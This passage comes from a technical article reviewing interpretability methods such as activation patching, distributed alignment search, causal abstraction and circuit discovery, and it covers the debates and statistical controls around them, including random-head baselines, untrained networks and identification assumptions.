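Suppose we guess that h₁ stores x₁. We run the network on the base input (0, 1) but replace h₁ with 0.60, its value on the source input (1, 1). If the guess is right, the network should now behave as if both inputs were 1. But it outputs 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, or "false". Patching along v = (0.94, 0.34) gives the hidden values (0.60, 1.28) and an output of 0.08, or "true". The network keeps x₁ separate from x₂, but along a direction that combines both neurons.

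*Distributed alignment search* (DAS), which the same paper introduced, finds such directions by gradient descent:

1. The researcher writes down a high-level causal model of the task, with one or more intermediate variables, and chooses a layer to search.
2. For a base and a source input, the high-level model gives the output that should follow if one variable took its source value.
3. The method rotates the layer's activations, replaces a few of the rotated coordinates with their source values, rotates everything back and runs the rest of the network.
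4. It adjusts the rotation to bring the network's output closer to the high-level model's prediction. The network's weights stay fixed.

The researcher normally chooses how many coordinates each variable gets, though a variant in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns this number too. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the remaining coordinates as a subspace for activity irrelevant to the behaviour.

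The score is the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of patches after which the network gives the output that the high-level model predicts. It is based on the theory of *causal abstraction*, which defines when a simple causal model faithfully describes a complicated one. The description is faithful if intervening on the network and then translating its state into high-level variables gives the same result as translating first and then intervening on the high-level model.

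A perfect DAS score can leave open which variable a subspace represents. DAS scored 100% on a small network that receives four items, w, x, y and z, and reports whether "w equals x" has the same truth value as "y equals z". This network represented the two equalities separately from the items. DAS also scored 100% on a language model that judges whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal", but that subspace held the identities of the two words rather than a separate representation of the relation between them.

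### Two inert directions that combine into an active one

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) raise a more serious problem: patching can make a direction affect the output when it normally doesn't. Suppose a layer has two units, h₁ and h₂, and the output is y = h₂. On real data, h₁ varies between 0 and 1, but h₂ is always 0. The source input gives (1, 0) and the base input gives (0, 0).

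| What we patch | Hidden values afterwards | Change in y |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | (1, 0) | 0 |
| h₂ | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Both units | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The diagonal | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |

The diagonal is v = (0.71, 0.71). Its value p is 0.71 for the source and 0 for the base, so the patch adds 0.71 × (0.71, 0.71) = (0.5, 0.5). The difference in p comes entirely from h₁, but the patch also raises h₂, which drives the output, to 0.5, a value no real input produces.

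Makelov and colleagues call h₁ *causally disconnected* and h₂ *dormant*. A search for the most effective direction will find a combination of the two. Patching along a direction at an angle α from h₁ changes y by cos α · sin α, which is largest at 45°, where h₁ and h₂ contribute equally. They prove that an equal mixture is also the most effective in the general case.

MLP layers have many dimensions available for such combinations. In GPT-2 Small, each layer has 3,072 hidden neurons, and its output weights map their activations to 768 numbers. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations therefore affect nothing downstream, although they can still vary with the prompt.

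### Name position in GPT-2

The main experiment again used the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the S-inhibition heads, which pass on the position of the repeated name, and the name movers, which use it. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from this MLP.

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for name position in this MLP's hidden activations and another in the residual stream just after the layer. They patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the two names, and tested the directions on names, objects, places and a sentence template that were not in the DAS training data.

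"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" recommends checking a direction by splitting it into a part that later weights read and a part they ignore. The ignored part can't affect the output by itself. If the network uses the direction, patching along only the part that is read should work about as well as patching along the whole direction. For the residual stream, the paper counts as "read" whatever the three name mover heads use to compute where to attend.

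| Patched activations | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction, part read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP direction, part ignored | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual direction, part read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual direction, part ignored | 13.9% | 0.4% |

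A figure above 100% means the model now gives the wrong name a higher logit on average. Replacing the whole MLP layer slightly strengthened the right answer, but replacing just one direction within it removed almost half of the logit difference. Most of that effect disappeared when the ignored part of the direction was removed, while the residual direction kept nearly all of its effect.

A second method, which did not use DAS, supports the residual direction. Makelov and colleagues calculated which direction the name movers' attention is most sensitive to. Patching along this direction removed 111.5% of the logit difference. Its cosine similarity with the DAS direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions.

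The researchers' best evidence against the MLP direction comes from a copy of the MLP with random weights. They searched the copy's hidden activations with DAS, then added the change that the patch produced to the real layer's output. The effect was even larger than in the trained layer. To find such a direction, DAS therefore needs only a layer in the right place whose inputs include name position. The researchers expect similar directions in any MLP layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

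The same pattern appeared in factual recall. DAS found directions in the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL, and patching along them changed the model's answer for one fact to the answer for another, such as the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome. Removing the ignored part of these directions eliminated the effect, and patching the whole layer had almost no effect.

Makelov and colleagues also show that in layers 20 to 35, ROME's weight edits are nearly equivalent to interventions along a single direction, and that these interventions also fail without the ignored part. This would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit a fact in layers where tracing did not locate it, since an edit can work through a dormant direction whether or not the layer stored the fact.

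They still recommend DAS, but at bottlenecks such as the residual stream, which every earlier component at that position must write to. They also recommend checking its results with evidence other than the final output.

### The dispute over the word "illusion"

The developers of DAS answered in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They object first that the recommended test can reject a direction that the network does use. Their example is a toy network from the original paper, with an input x:

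(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x)

output = 2h₂ + h₃ = x

Here h₃ carries the input to the output. Patching h₃ from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output from 1 to 5, and so does patching along the diagonal of h₁ and h₂. Makelov and colleagues regard h₃ as genuine and the diagonal as illusory. But the output depends only on the component of the activations along (0, 2, 1), and h₃ does not lie along that direction. Removing the part of h₃ that doesn't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, which is 20% of the original effect.

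The same calculation leaves the illusory diagonal with 40%, so the test ranks the two directions in the wrong order. The result also depends on rescaling. If we rescale the remaining part to length 1, as the original experiments did, both directions keep their full effect. Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that rescaling makes the loss larger, but in this network it removes the loss. This network has a single output, so every direction that affects it leaves the same remainder, and the rescaled test can't distinguish them. The test is more informative for a GPT-2 MLP layer, whose output depends on 768 dimensions of its hidden activations.

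The second objection is that the effect is too small. Wu and colleagues regard an accuracy of 4.2% as a failure to find anything, since DAS often scores far higher, such as around 85% in a study of the language model Alpaca. They also point out that a small change in probability can remove a large share of a logit difference. If the patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves, but the model's answer stays the same.

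That warning about the measure is fair, but it doesn't apply here, because the average logit difference was about 3.5 and removing 46.7% of it is a change of roughly 1.6. Makelov and colleagues add that four heads write the position signal and three mainly read it, so a component that shifts the answer halfway is important even if it can't flip the answer alone. Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the factual-recall experiment, which trained each direction on a single pair of facts. A direction trained this way only has to make the model return the source's answer, and there is no evidence that it would work for any other fact.

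Wu and colleagues mainly object to the word "illusion". They think these directions are facts about how networks distribute information, and that a good method should discover them. In the two-unit example, patching along the diagonal changes y by 0.5, and patching along the opposite diagonal, (0.71, −0.71), changes it by −0.5. We could describe the layer as sending two signals that cancel, which would agree with every ordinary run. Likewise, a network that computes x − x + x copies its input in two ways, and they accept both as correct abstractions.

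Makelov and colleagues concede that their illusory direction looks genuine in a rotated coordinate system. They still consider a pair of cancelling signals an unlikely explanation, because almost every MLP layer between two communicating components would have to contain one, even layers with random weights. They also argue that attention heads and MLP layers perform different kinds of computation, which makes them better units of explanation than arbitrary mixtures of activations.

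Wu and colleagues largely agree with the measurements. They repeated the search, got an accuracy of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, and also concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about name position. Atticus Geiger is listed as an author of both their reply and the 2024 conference version of the paper it criticises.

Wu and colleagues accept a variable as part of an explanation if intervening on it changes the output as the high-level model predicts, and they allow that several such explanations can be correct. Makelov and colleagues also require the variable to carry the information when nobody intervenes. Their requirement seems right for attributing an output to a part of the network. Patching the whole MLP layer from a prompt with the names reversed does not weaken the right answer, so name position doesn't affect the answer through that layer. Someone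 who only wants to change the model's answers can use the direction regardless of its ordinary role.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

DAS only rotates activations, so it assumes that a network encodes each variable linearly, in a fixed set of directions. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, allow the map between activations and variables to be any invertible function. They prove that any algorithm for a task is then a perfect abstraction of any network, provided that interventions only copy in values that real inputs produce and that five assumptions hold:

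- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem is less surprising given how patching works under such a map. Patching combines coordinates from two inputs into a state that neither produced. A sufficiently flexible map can translate this state back into whatever activations give the output that the algorithm predicts. The prediction then succeeds because of the map, and would succeed for a different algorithm with a different map.

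The experiments go further than the theorem because they include networks that could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues repeated the equality experiment with a three-layer network. With rotations, accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network held the equalities. With non-linear maps, this drop disappeared, and an untrained network reached more than 80% accuracy.

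They also tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the indirect-object task. Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the sentence has the pattern "A and B, A gave to" or "A and B, B gave to". Non-linear maps matched this algorithm to randomly initialised models with 100% accuracy. The maps also matched it, though less accurately, to trained models too small to have learned the task.

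Accuracy was low on test sentences whose names differed from those in the training sentences, so the map had apparently learned particular names. For a third equality-task algorithm, which copies the first item, accuracy stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited size of their non-linear map.

Restricting the map to rotations avoids the theorem. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, as we would expect if the maps were detecting something the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't formally justify preferring linear maps. The restriction also doesn't prevent the earlier problem, because the MLP direction in GPT-2 was linear and worked on new names.

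### One small network, thousands of explanations

There can be more than one explanation of a network even when researchers choose whole neurons and don't train any map. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so it was small enough to check every possible circuit. They asked whether only one explanation meets the usual criteria, a question analogous to identification in statistics.

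They first looked for circuits and then interpreted them. Of all the subsets of neurons and connections, 85 computed XOR perfectly with everything else removed. They then counted the ways to label each circuit's neurons with logic gates consistent with the activations, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit.

Next, they started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network, as DAS does. XOR can be computed as "a or b, but not both", or as "a without b, or b without a", and there are many longer versions. They tested two algorithms and found 159 mappings of them onto neurons with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. Both algorithms had such mappings, so they could not tell from the score which one the network used.

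The totals overstate the variety, since two circuits count as different even if they share most of their connections. But the problem also appeared in other networks. When Méloux and colleagues increased the width of the hidden layers from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates.

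Larger networks are impossible to search completely, but in one trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. This suggests that size doesn't remove the problem, although it is weak evidence about language models, which have a different architecture and far more varied training data.

Méloux and colleagues note that several explanations may be acceptable when the goal is to predict or control the network, and they interpret the dispute over DAS this way. Someone who wants to know which algorithm produced an output needs stricter criteria. Méloux and colleagues suggest, for example, that an explanation should account for all of the network's states and give causal grounds for leaving out any component.

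### Choosing the variable independently

Patching along a direction has a definite, measurable effect. A problem arises when a researcher chooses the direction because patching it works, then cites that success as evidence that the network uses it. Attributing an output to the direction therefore also requires assuming that something other than the patch's success determines which variables the researcher intervenes on.

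The boundaries of heads and layers meet this condition because the architecture fixes them before any experiment, but they may be too coarse. Makelov and colleagues found a direction that meets it at a finer scale. They derived this direction from the name movers' attention, using what later heads respond to without optimising the model's answers, and could then compare it with the result from DAS.

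*Sparse autoencoders* are another source of variables. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature corresponds to a direction. Training selects features for accurate reconstruction and sparsity, independently of their effect on a particular answer. A researcher can then patch a feature to test whether it affects that answer. Much of this independence is lost if the researcher searches thousands of features and reports only those with the largest effects. The method also relies on the assumption of linear encoding, and Sutter and colleagues cite it among the work that depends on that hypothesis.

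A researcher who has to search for a variable by its effect can use new inputs and untrained networks as controls. Testing with different names revealed the problem with the non-linear maps but not with the MLP direction in GPT-2. Repeating the search with random weights revealed the problem with both, because a search that succeeds equally well in an untrained component can't show what the trained one has learned.

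## From a measured effect to a causal claim

Patching a direction in GPT-2's MLP changed the model's answers, but this didn't show that the network normally uses that direction. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that moving from a measured effect to a claim about how a network works takes assumptions, and that researchers rarely state them. Their subject is *mechanistic interpretability*, the field that tries to explain networks by their internal parts. For activation patching, they list three assumptions:

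- *Circuit completeness*: the chosen components account for all the causal pathways.
- *Pathway exclusivity*: patching does not activate dormant parallel circuits.
- *Metric sufficiency*: the outcome measure reflects the property that the claim is about.

A researcher can directly measure how patching one head changes the logit difference without making any of these assumptions. The assumptions are needed to claim that the patched components are the mechanism behind a behaviour. Lin and Liu's main complaint is that papers support such claims with a score, such as a circuit's faithfulness, instead of the assumptions that would connect the score to the claim.

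### An audit of stated assumptions

Lin and Liu coded ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing (training a classifier to read a concept from activations).

| Question | Result for ten papers |
|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim? | 2 explicitly but without a basis for identification, 8 implicitly |
| Does the main text state the assumptions? | 0 in a dedicated section, 6 partly, 4 not at all |
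| Does the paper include a test that could refute them? | 0 yes, 3 a sensitivity analysis only, 7 no |
| Does a score take the place of the assumptions? | 5 yes, 3 partly, 2 no |

The study covers ten papers chosen by hand and coded by one person. It acknowledges that these counts can't estimate how common the problem is.

In a second audit, two coders assessed 30 papers from only their titles, abstracts, types of method, venues and years. Neither coder found a dedicated section on assumptions in any paper. Abstracts have no sections, so the count had to be zero and can't show that the full texts lack such a section, though Lin and Liu call it their robust finding. The coders also judged that 19 to 26 of the papers, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements, gave a score in place of assumptions. This count has a similar weakness, because abstracts have room for results but seldom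 for the assumptions behind them.

The coders agreed about whether the authors disclosed their assumptions in only 57% of papers. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.26. Lin and Liu take this as further evidence that papers are unclear about their assumptions. It could also mean that the rubric is unclear, or that the coders had to guess about texts they hadn't seen.

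Lin and Liu's audit of ten papers used the main texts, but some of its descriptions are wrong. They write that Wang and colleagues patched ten heads in GPT-2 Small, but the circuit has 26. They also write that Wang and colleagues included no test that could refute their assumptions and never addressed the possibility of parallel pathways. In fact, Wang and colleagues tested whether the circuit was complete, reported that it wasn't, and discovered the backup heads, which are parallel pathways.

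Lin and Liu also say that Makelov and colleagues activated a direction orthogonal to the patched one and got the same change in behaviour. In the name-position experiment, the effect depended on combining two orthogonal parts, and removing either one eliminated most of it.

These errors weaken the counts more than they weaken the proposal. Lin and Liu want authors to state in the abstract whether a claim is causal and what identifies it, list the assumptions in a numbered section, test each one or say what would refute it, and explain how the conclusions change if it fails. Most of the benefit would come from the last two requirements, which a paper can meet without a special section. Lin and Liu warn that a required section could become boilerplate.

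In a similar pilot study of 186 claims in 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half the claims could be read as stronger than their evidence supported. They judged the strength of a claim partly by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", and they concede that some authors may use these words by convention, without intending a stronger claim.

### Hypotheses that the evidence cannot separate

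Joshi and colleagues want authors to specify the *equivalence class* as well as the estimand and the class of interventions. The equivalence class is the set of hypotheses that fit the available evidence equally well. If the equivalence class contains several circuits, the evidence doesn't support calling any of them "the" circuit.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a small network. Two hidden units, A and B, each copy a binary input X, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. Three circuits could explain the output: A alone, B alone, or both. Each circuit predicts the network's output by running only its units, with any others set to 0.

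| Input and intervention | Network | A alone | B alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0, do(A = 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 0, do(B = 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first two rows correspond to the usual test of faithfulness, and all three circuits pass it. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't settle the choice, since A and B are interchangeable. The last two rows rule out every circuit except the one with both units. More kinds of intervention can therefore shrink the equivalence class, but in a large network researchers seldom know in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

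How small the class needs to be depends on the purpose. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering a model may only require finding the subspace that holds a group of related concepts, whereas editing its knowledge requires separating the individual elements.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the same reasoning to mediation. Once a researcher has specified the network, the prompts and the intervention, a component's indirect effect has only one value, so it is identified. The claim that a component with a large effect is the *locus* of a mechanism is not identified, because several pathways may each be enough to produce the behaviour. In the small network, setting A to 1 when X = 0 raises the output by 1, and so does setting B to 1. Both effects are exact, but neither shows that the network transmits the input through A rather than B.

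The paper attributes this to redundancy, but "locus" is also poorly defined. If it means the only unit that can restore the output by itself, two interventions are enough to show that this network has no locus. If it means the place where a network stores a fact, it isn't clear that any set of patching effects would identify that place. The effects Meng and colleagues measured in the middle MLP layers can therefore be correct even if GPT-2 XL doesn't store its facts there.

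### Counterfactuals for a single prompt

Joshi and colleagues write in their abstract that counterfactual claims about a single prompt "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". However, a researcher can check claims about activations by rerunning the prompt with the random seed fixed.

In their example, a model complies with a harmful request, and they accept that changing an activation would have made the model refuse in that forward pass. They warn only that this may not hold for other prompts. They are stricter about necessity, which they say patching can't establish without "a structural model specifying what is held fixed". But the network already is a structural model, so a researcher who ablates a component only has to say whether later components may recompute their outputs. This matters when backup heads can compensate for the ablated component.

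Patching studies measure the effect on each prompt before averaging. A researcher who keeps the result for each prompt can make claims about single prompts, which the average alone doesn't support.

When a model samples its outputs, measuring the counterfactual effect of a patch requires using the same random numbers with and without it. Suppose a model refuses a request with probability 0.6, and patching lowers this to 0.5. The model refuses whenever a random number between 0 and 1 is below the refusal probability. If we keep the number fixed, the patch turns one sixth of the refusals into compliance. If we draw a new number for the patched run, half of them change, but some of those changes are due to the new number rather than the patch.

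The claim by Joshi and colleagues is much more convincing for concepts. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request, and we ask whether it would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful. Two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, are both 1 for every request in our data that people label harmful and 0 for all others, but only h₂ affects refusal. Both are 0 for the request in question. If we set h₁ to 1, the model still complies, but if we set h₂ to 1, it refuses. We can verify both results, but we can't tell from them which unit represents recognising harm. If we choose h₂ because it changes the answer, we assume that recognising harm would have led to refusal, which is what we wanted to test.

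The controlled supervision that Joshi and colleagues describe could help here. Their autoencoder learns concepts from pairs of texts in which some of the concepts differ. It can separate sentiment from topic if sentiment sometimes changes without the topic, but it can only find a mixture if the two always change together.

The causal effect of a concept in the input, such as good service in a restaurant review, is hard to measure because we don't have the review the diner would have written if the service had been different, and rerunning the model can't supply it.

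### Intervals over prompts

Even when the effect on each prompt is exact, the average over a sample only estimates the average over the distribution that the prompts came from. For n independent prompts whose effects have standard deviation s, an approximate 95% interval is:

mean effect ± 1.96 · s / √n

If the mean effect is 0.3 and the standard deviation across prompts, s, is 1, the 95% interval runs from 0.10 to 0.50 with 100 prompts and from 0.28 to 0.32 with 10,000. The interval will be too narrow if the prompts aren't independent, for example because many decisions come from the same text. It can also mislead if the researcher picked the components for their large effects on those same prompts. Testing the chosen components on held-out prompts avoids this selection bias.

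Even when the interval for a component's effect excludes zero, we may still know little about the component's role. Saha Roy (2026), in *Characterize Then Distill*, studied how the language model Qwen3-14B assigns diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries. The prompt lists 5,651 possible codes, and the model writes each code one token at a time. A code's first letter indicates its chapter, a broad clinical area. The study measured how much removing each of the model's 1,600 attention heads reduced the model's preference for the token it had written. The main analysis covered 2,064 chapter decisions in 100 of the model's reasoning texts and computed statistics per text to avoid treating every decision as independent.

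For comparison, Saha Roy applied the same procedure to places in ordinary prose where the model wasn't choosing a code, with a random letter as the target. After a correction meant to keep the expected share of false discoveries at 5%, the procedure flagged 309 heads as having a positive effect and 282 as having a negative one. If no head had any effect, the procedure with this correction would usually flag none.

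The 591 heads are therefore unlikely to be sampling errors. Saha Roy interprets them as heads that matter everywhere. This seems right, since removing a head can change the score of an arbitrary letter even if the head has nothing to do with diagnosis. A larger sample would probably flag more of them. Saha Roy therefore subtracts each head's effect in ordinary prose from its effect on a decision. When one half of the prose positions was tested against the other, the corrected procedure flagged no heads.

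### Random heads and untrained networks

A researcher can test whether a set of heads is special by comparing it with random sets of the same size. The table shows the results for chapter decisions in Saha Roy's study. The "bottom" heads are those with the lowest effects after the subtraction. A value above 1 in the first column means the model came to rank another letter higher.

| Heads | Preference lost on removal | Preference restored in another patient's summary |
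|---|---|---|
| Top 8 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Random 8 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Top 100 | 1.60 | 0.96 |
| Random 100 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Bottom 100 | 1.57 | −0.33 |

The top heads clearly have a larger effect than random heads, but on removal so do the bottom 100, which the procedure ranked as least specific to the decision. Saha Roy explains that the larger bottom sets include heads with large general effects. Most random heads have little effect on anything, so a larger effect than theirs on removal doesn't show that a set of heads is specific to the decision. Copying the heads' activations into another patient's summary does distinguish the top 100 from the bottom 100.

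Random sets can also vary a great deal. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) studied a model that answers questions about images. They took the top 100 heads from each of 12 versions of a method for finding heads that attend to the relevant part of an image. Their random sets were *layer-matched*, meaning they had the same number of heads in each layer as the selected sets, because a head's influence may depend on its depth.

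Each set of heads was tested in two ways. Masking stops the heads from attending to the image, to test whether the model needs them. Steering forces them to attend to a chosen region, to test whether they can change the answer. Two of the sets had masking effects of 0.116 and 0.126, while the averages for 250 random sets were close to zero. The discovered sets were 17 to 19 standard deviations above the random ones.

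For steering, none of the 12 sets of heads clearly beat its random counterparts. One of the two sets that did so well on masking had a steering effect of 0.148, with an interval over 400 test questions from 0.114 to 0.183. The interval excludes zero, so steering those particular heads works. But random sets averaged 0.147, so selecting heads by search was no better than choosing them at random. Individual random sets ranged from −0.34 to +0.84. According to Kadir and Sonntag, earlier studies of such heads by Gandikota and Bau (2026) and by Park and colleagues (2026) each used one random set, whose effect could have fallen anywhere in a range like this.

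The number of random sets also limits how strong the evidence can be. If b of R random sets score at least as high as the discovered one, the p-value is:

p = (b + 1) / (R + 1)

With one random set, p can't be lower than 0.5. With 20, the minimum is 0.048, or 0.57 after multiplying by 12 to correct for testing 12 discovered sets. With 250, the corrected minimum is 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

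Another control replaces the network's weights with random ones instead of replacing the chosen components. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this control to BERT. Classifiers trained on the activations of each layer predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than guessing. But no layer gave significantly better predictions than the same layer in 100 copies of BERT with random weights, so the result gave no evidence that training had created a representation of sentiment. The paper's title refers to a similar problem in a 2009 brain-scanning study. A dead salmon was shown photographs of people, and the standard analysis found related "brain activity" because it didn't correct for testing many locations at once.

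### Circuits for other tasks

A stricter comparison uses components that matter for something else. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, logic, name completion and science questions, from five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they selected the 10% of components with the highest estimated effects. The task's circuit consists of the components selected for at least half of the examples. They then measured two properties:

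- *Consistency* is the share of an example's components that belong to the task's circuit.
- *Specificity* is how much more accuracy a task loses when they remove its own circuit than when they remove another task's circuit.

The table compares circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP layers with circuits made of individual MLP neurons, for two methods of estimating effects, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP).

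| | Consistency (median), EAP-IG | Consistency (median), RelP | Specificity, EAP-IG | Specificity, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | 88.6% | 78.4% | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

For most tasks, removing the circuit of heads and layers did more damage than removing random components of the same number and type. But removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage, so the comparison with random components is not enough to conclude that the circuit explains the task.

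The circuits share most of their components. In one model, all six circuits had 17 components in common, 14 of them MLP layers. Merullo and colleagues (2024) interpreted a large overlap between two circuits as a sign that the tasks share an algorithm. But Li and Subramani find large overlaps even between addition and science questions, so the shared components may be ones that the model needs for almost every task.

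This result has limits. If removing either of two circuits leaves a model with almost no correct answers, the effects of the two removals must be similar, even if each circuit also contains parts specific to its task. The addition circuit does contain such parts. Removing only the components it didn't share with another task's circuit cut accuracy by 95% on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks. The results also depend on the method. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks was 0.56, while the overlap between circuits from EAP-IG and RelP for the same task was only 0.23. The GPT-2 circuit of Wang and colleagues contains only attention heads, so the overlap between MLP layers isn't evidence against it.

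The neuron circuits, by contrast, are specific to a task, but few of their neurons recur from one example to the next. An effect averaged over examples may therefore describe a set of neurons that the model seldom uses together.

### New kinds of prompt

An effect measured on prompts from a single source may not hold on other prompts. Suppose an attention head has an effect of 2 on questions and 0 on statements. A sample of 10,000 questions would give a narrow confidence interval around 2, and the head would have a larger effect than random heads that do nothing, however many were tested. Neither result would show that the head has no effect on statements. To claim that the effect holds more widely, a researcher has to measure it on another kind of prompt.

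Testing the same heads in a new setting shows whether those heads matter there, while repeating the search shows whether the method works there. Saha Roy repeated the search on the same discharge summaries with a short list of likely codes instead of all 5,651. For each kind of decision, 31 or 32 of the top 40 heads were the same as before. The top 8 for chapter decisions changed more, and restored 0.47 of the preference instead of 0.67. The method also found heads that outperformed random ones when the model was labelling legal documents and writing code, but this doesn't show that the diagnosis heads have the same function in those tasks.

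Kadir and Sonntag tested four of their sets of heads on eight collections of images and questions unrelated to the original search. Masking these sets had effects of 0.143 to 0.225, compared with 0.011 to 0.023 for random heads. The four sets also beat random heads at steering, but they compared each with only one random set. Random sets had varied widely before, so the steering result is weak evidence, much less secure than the masking result.
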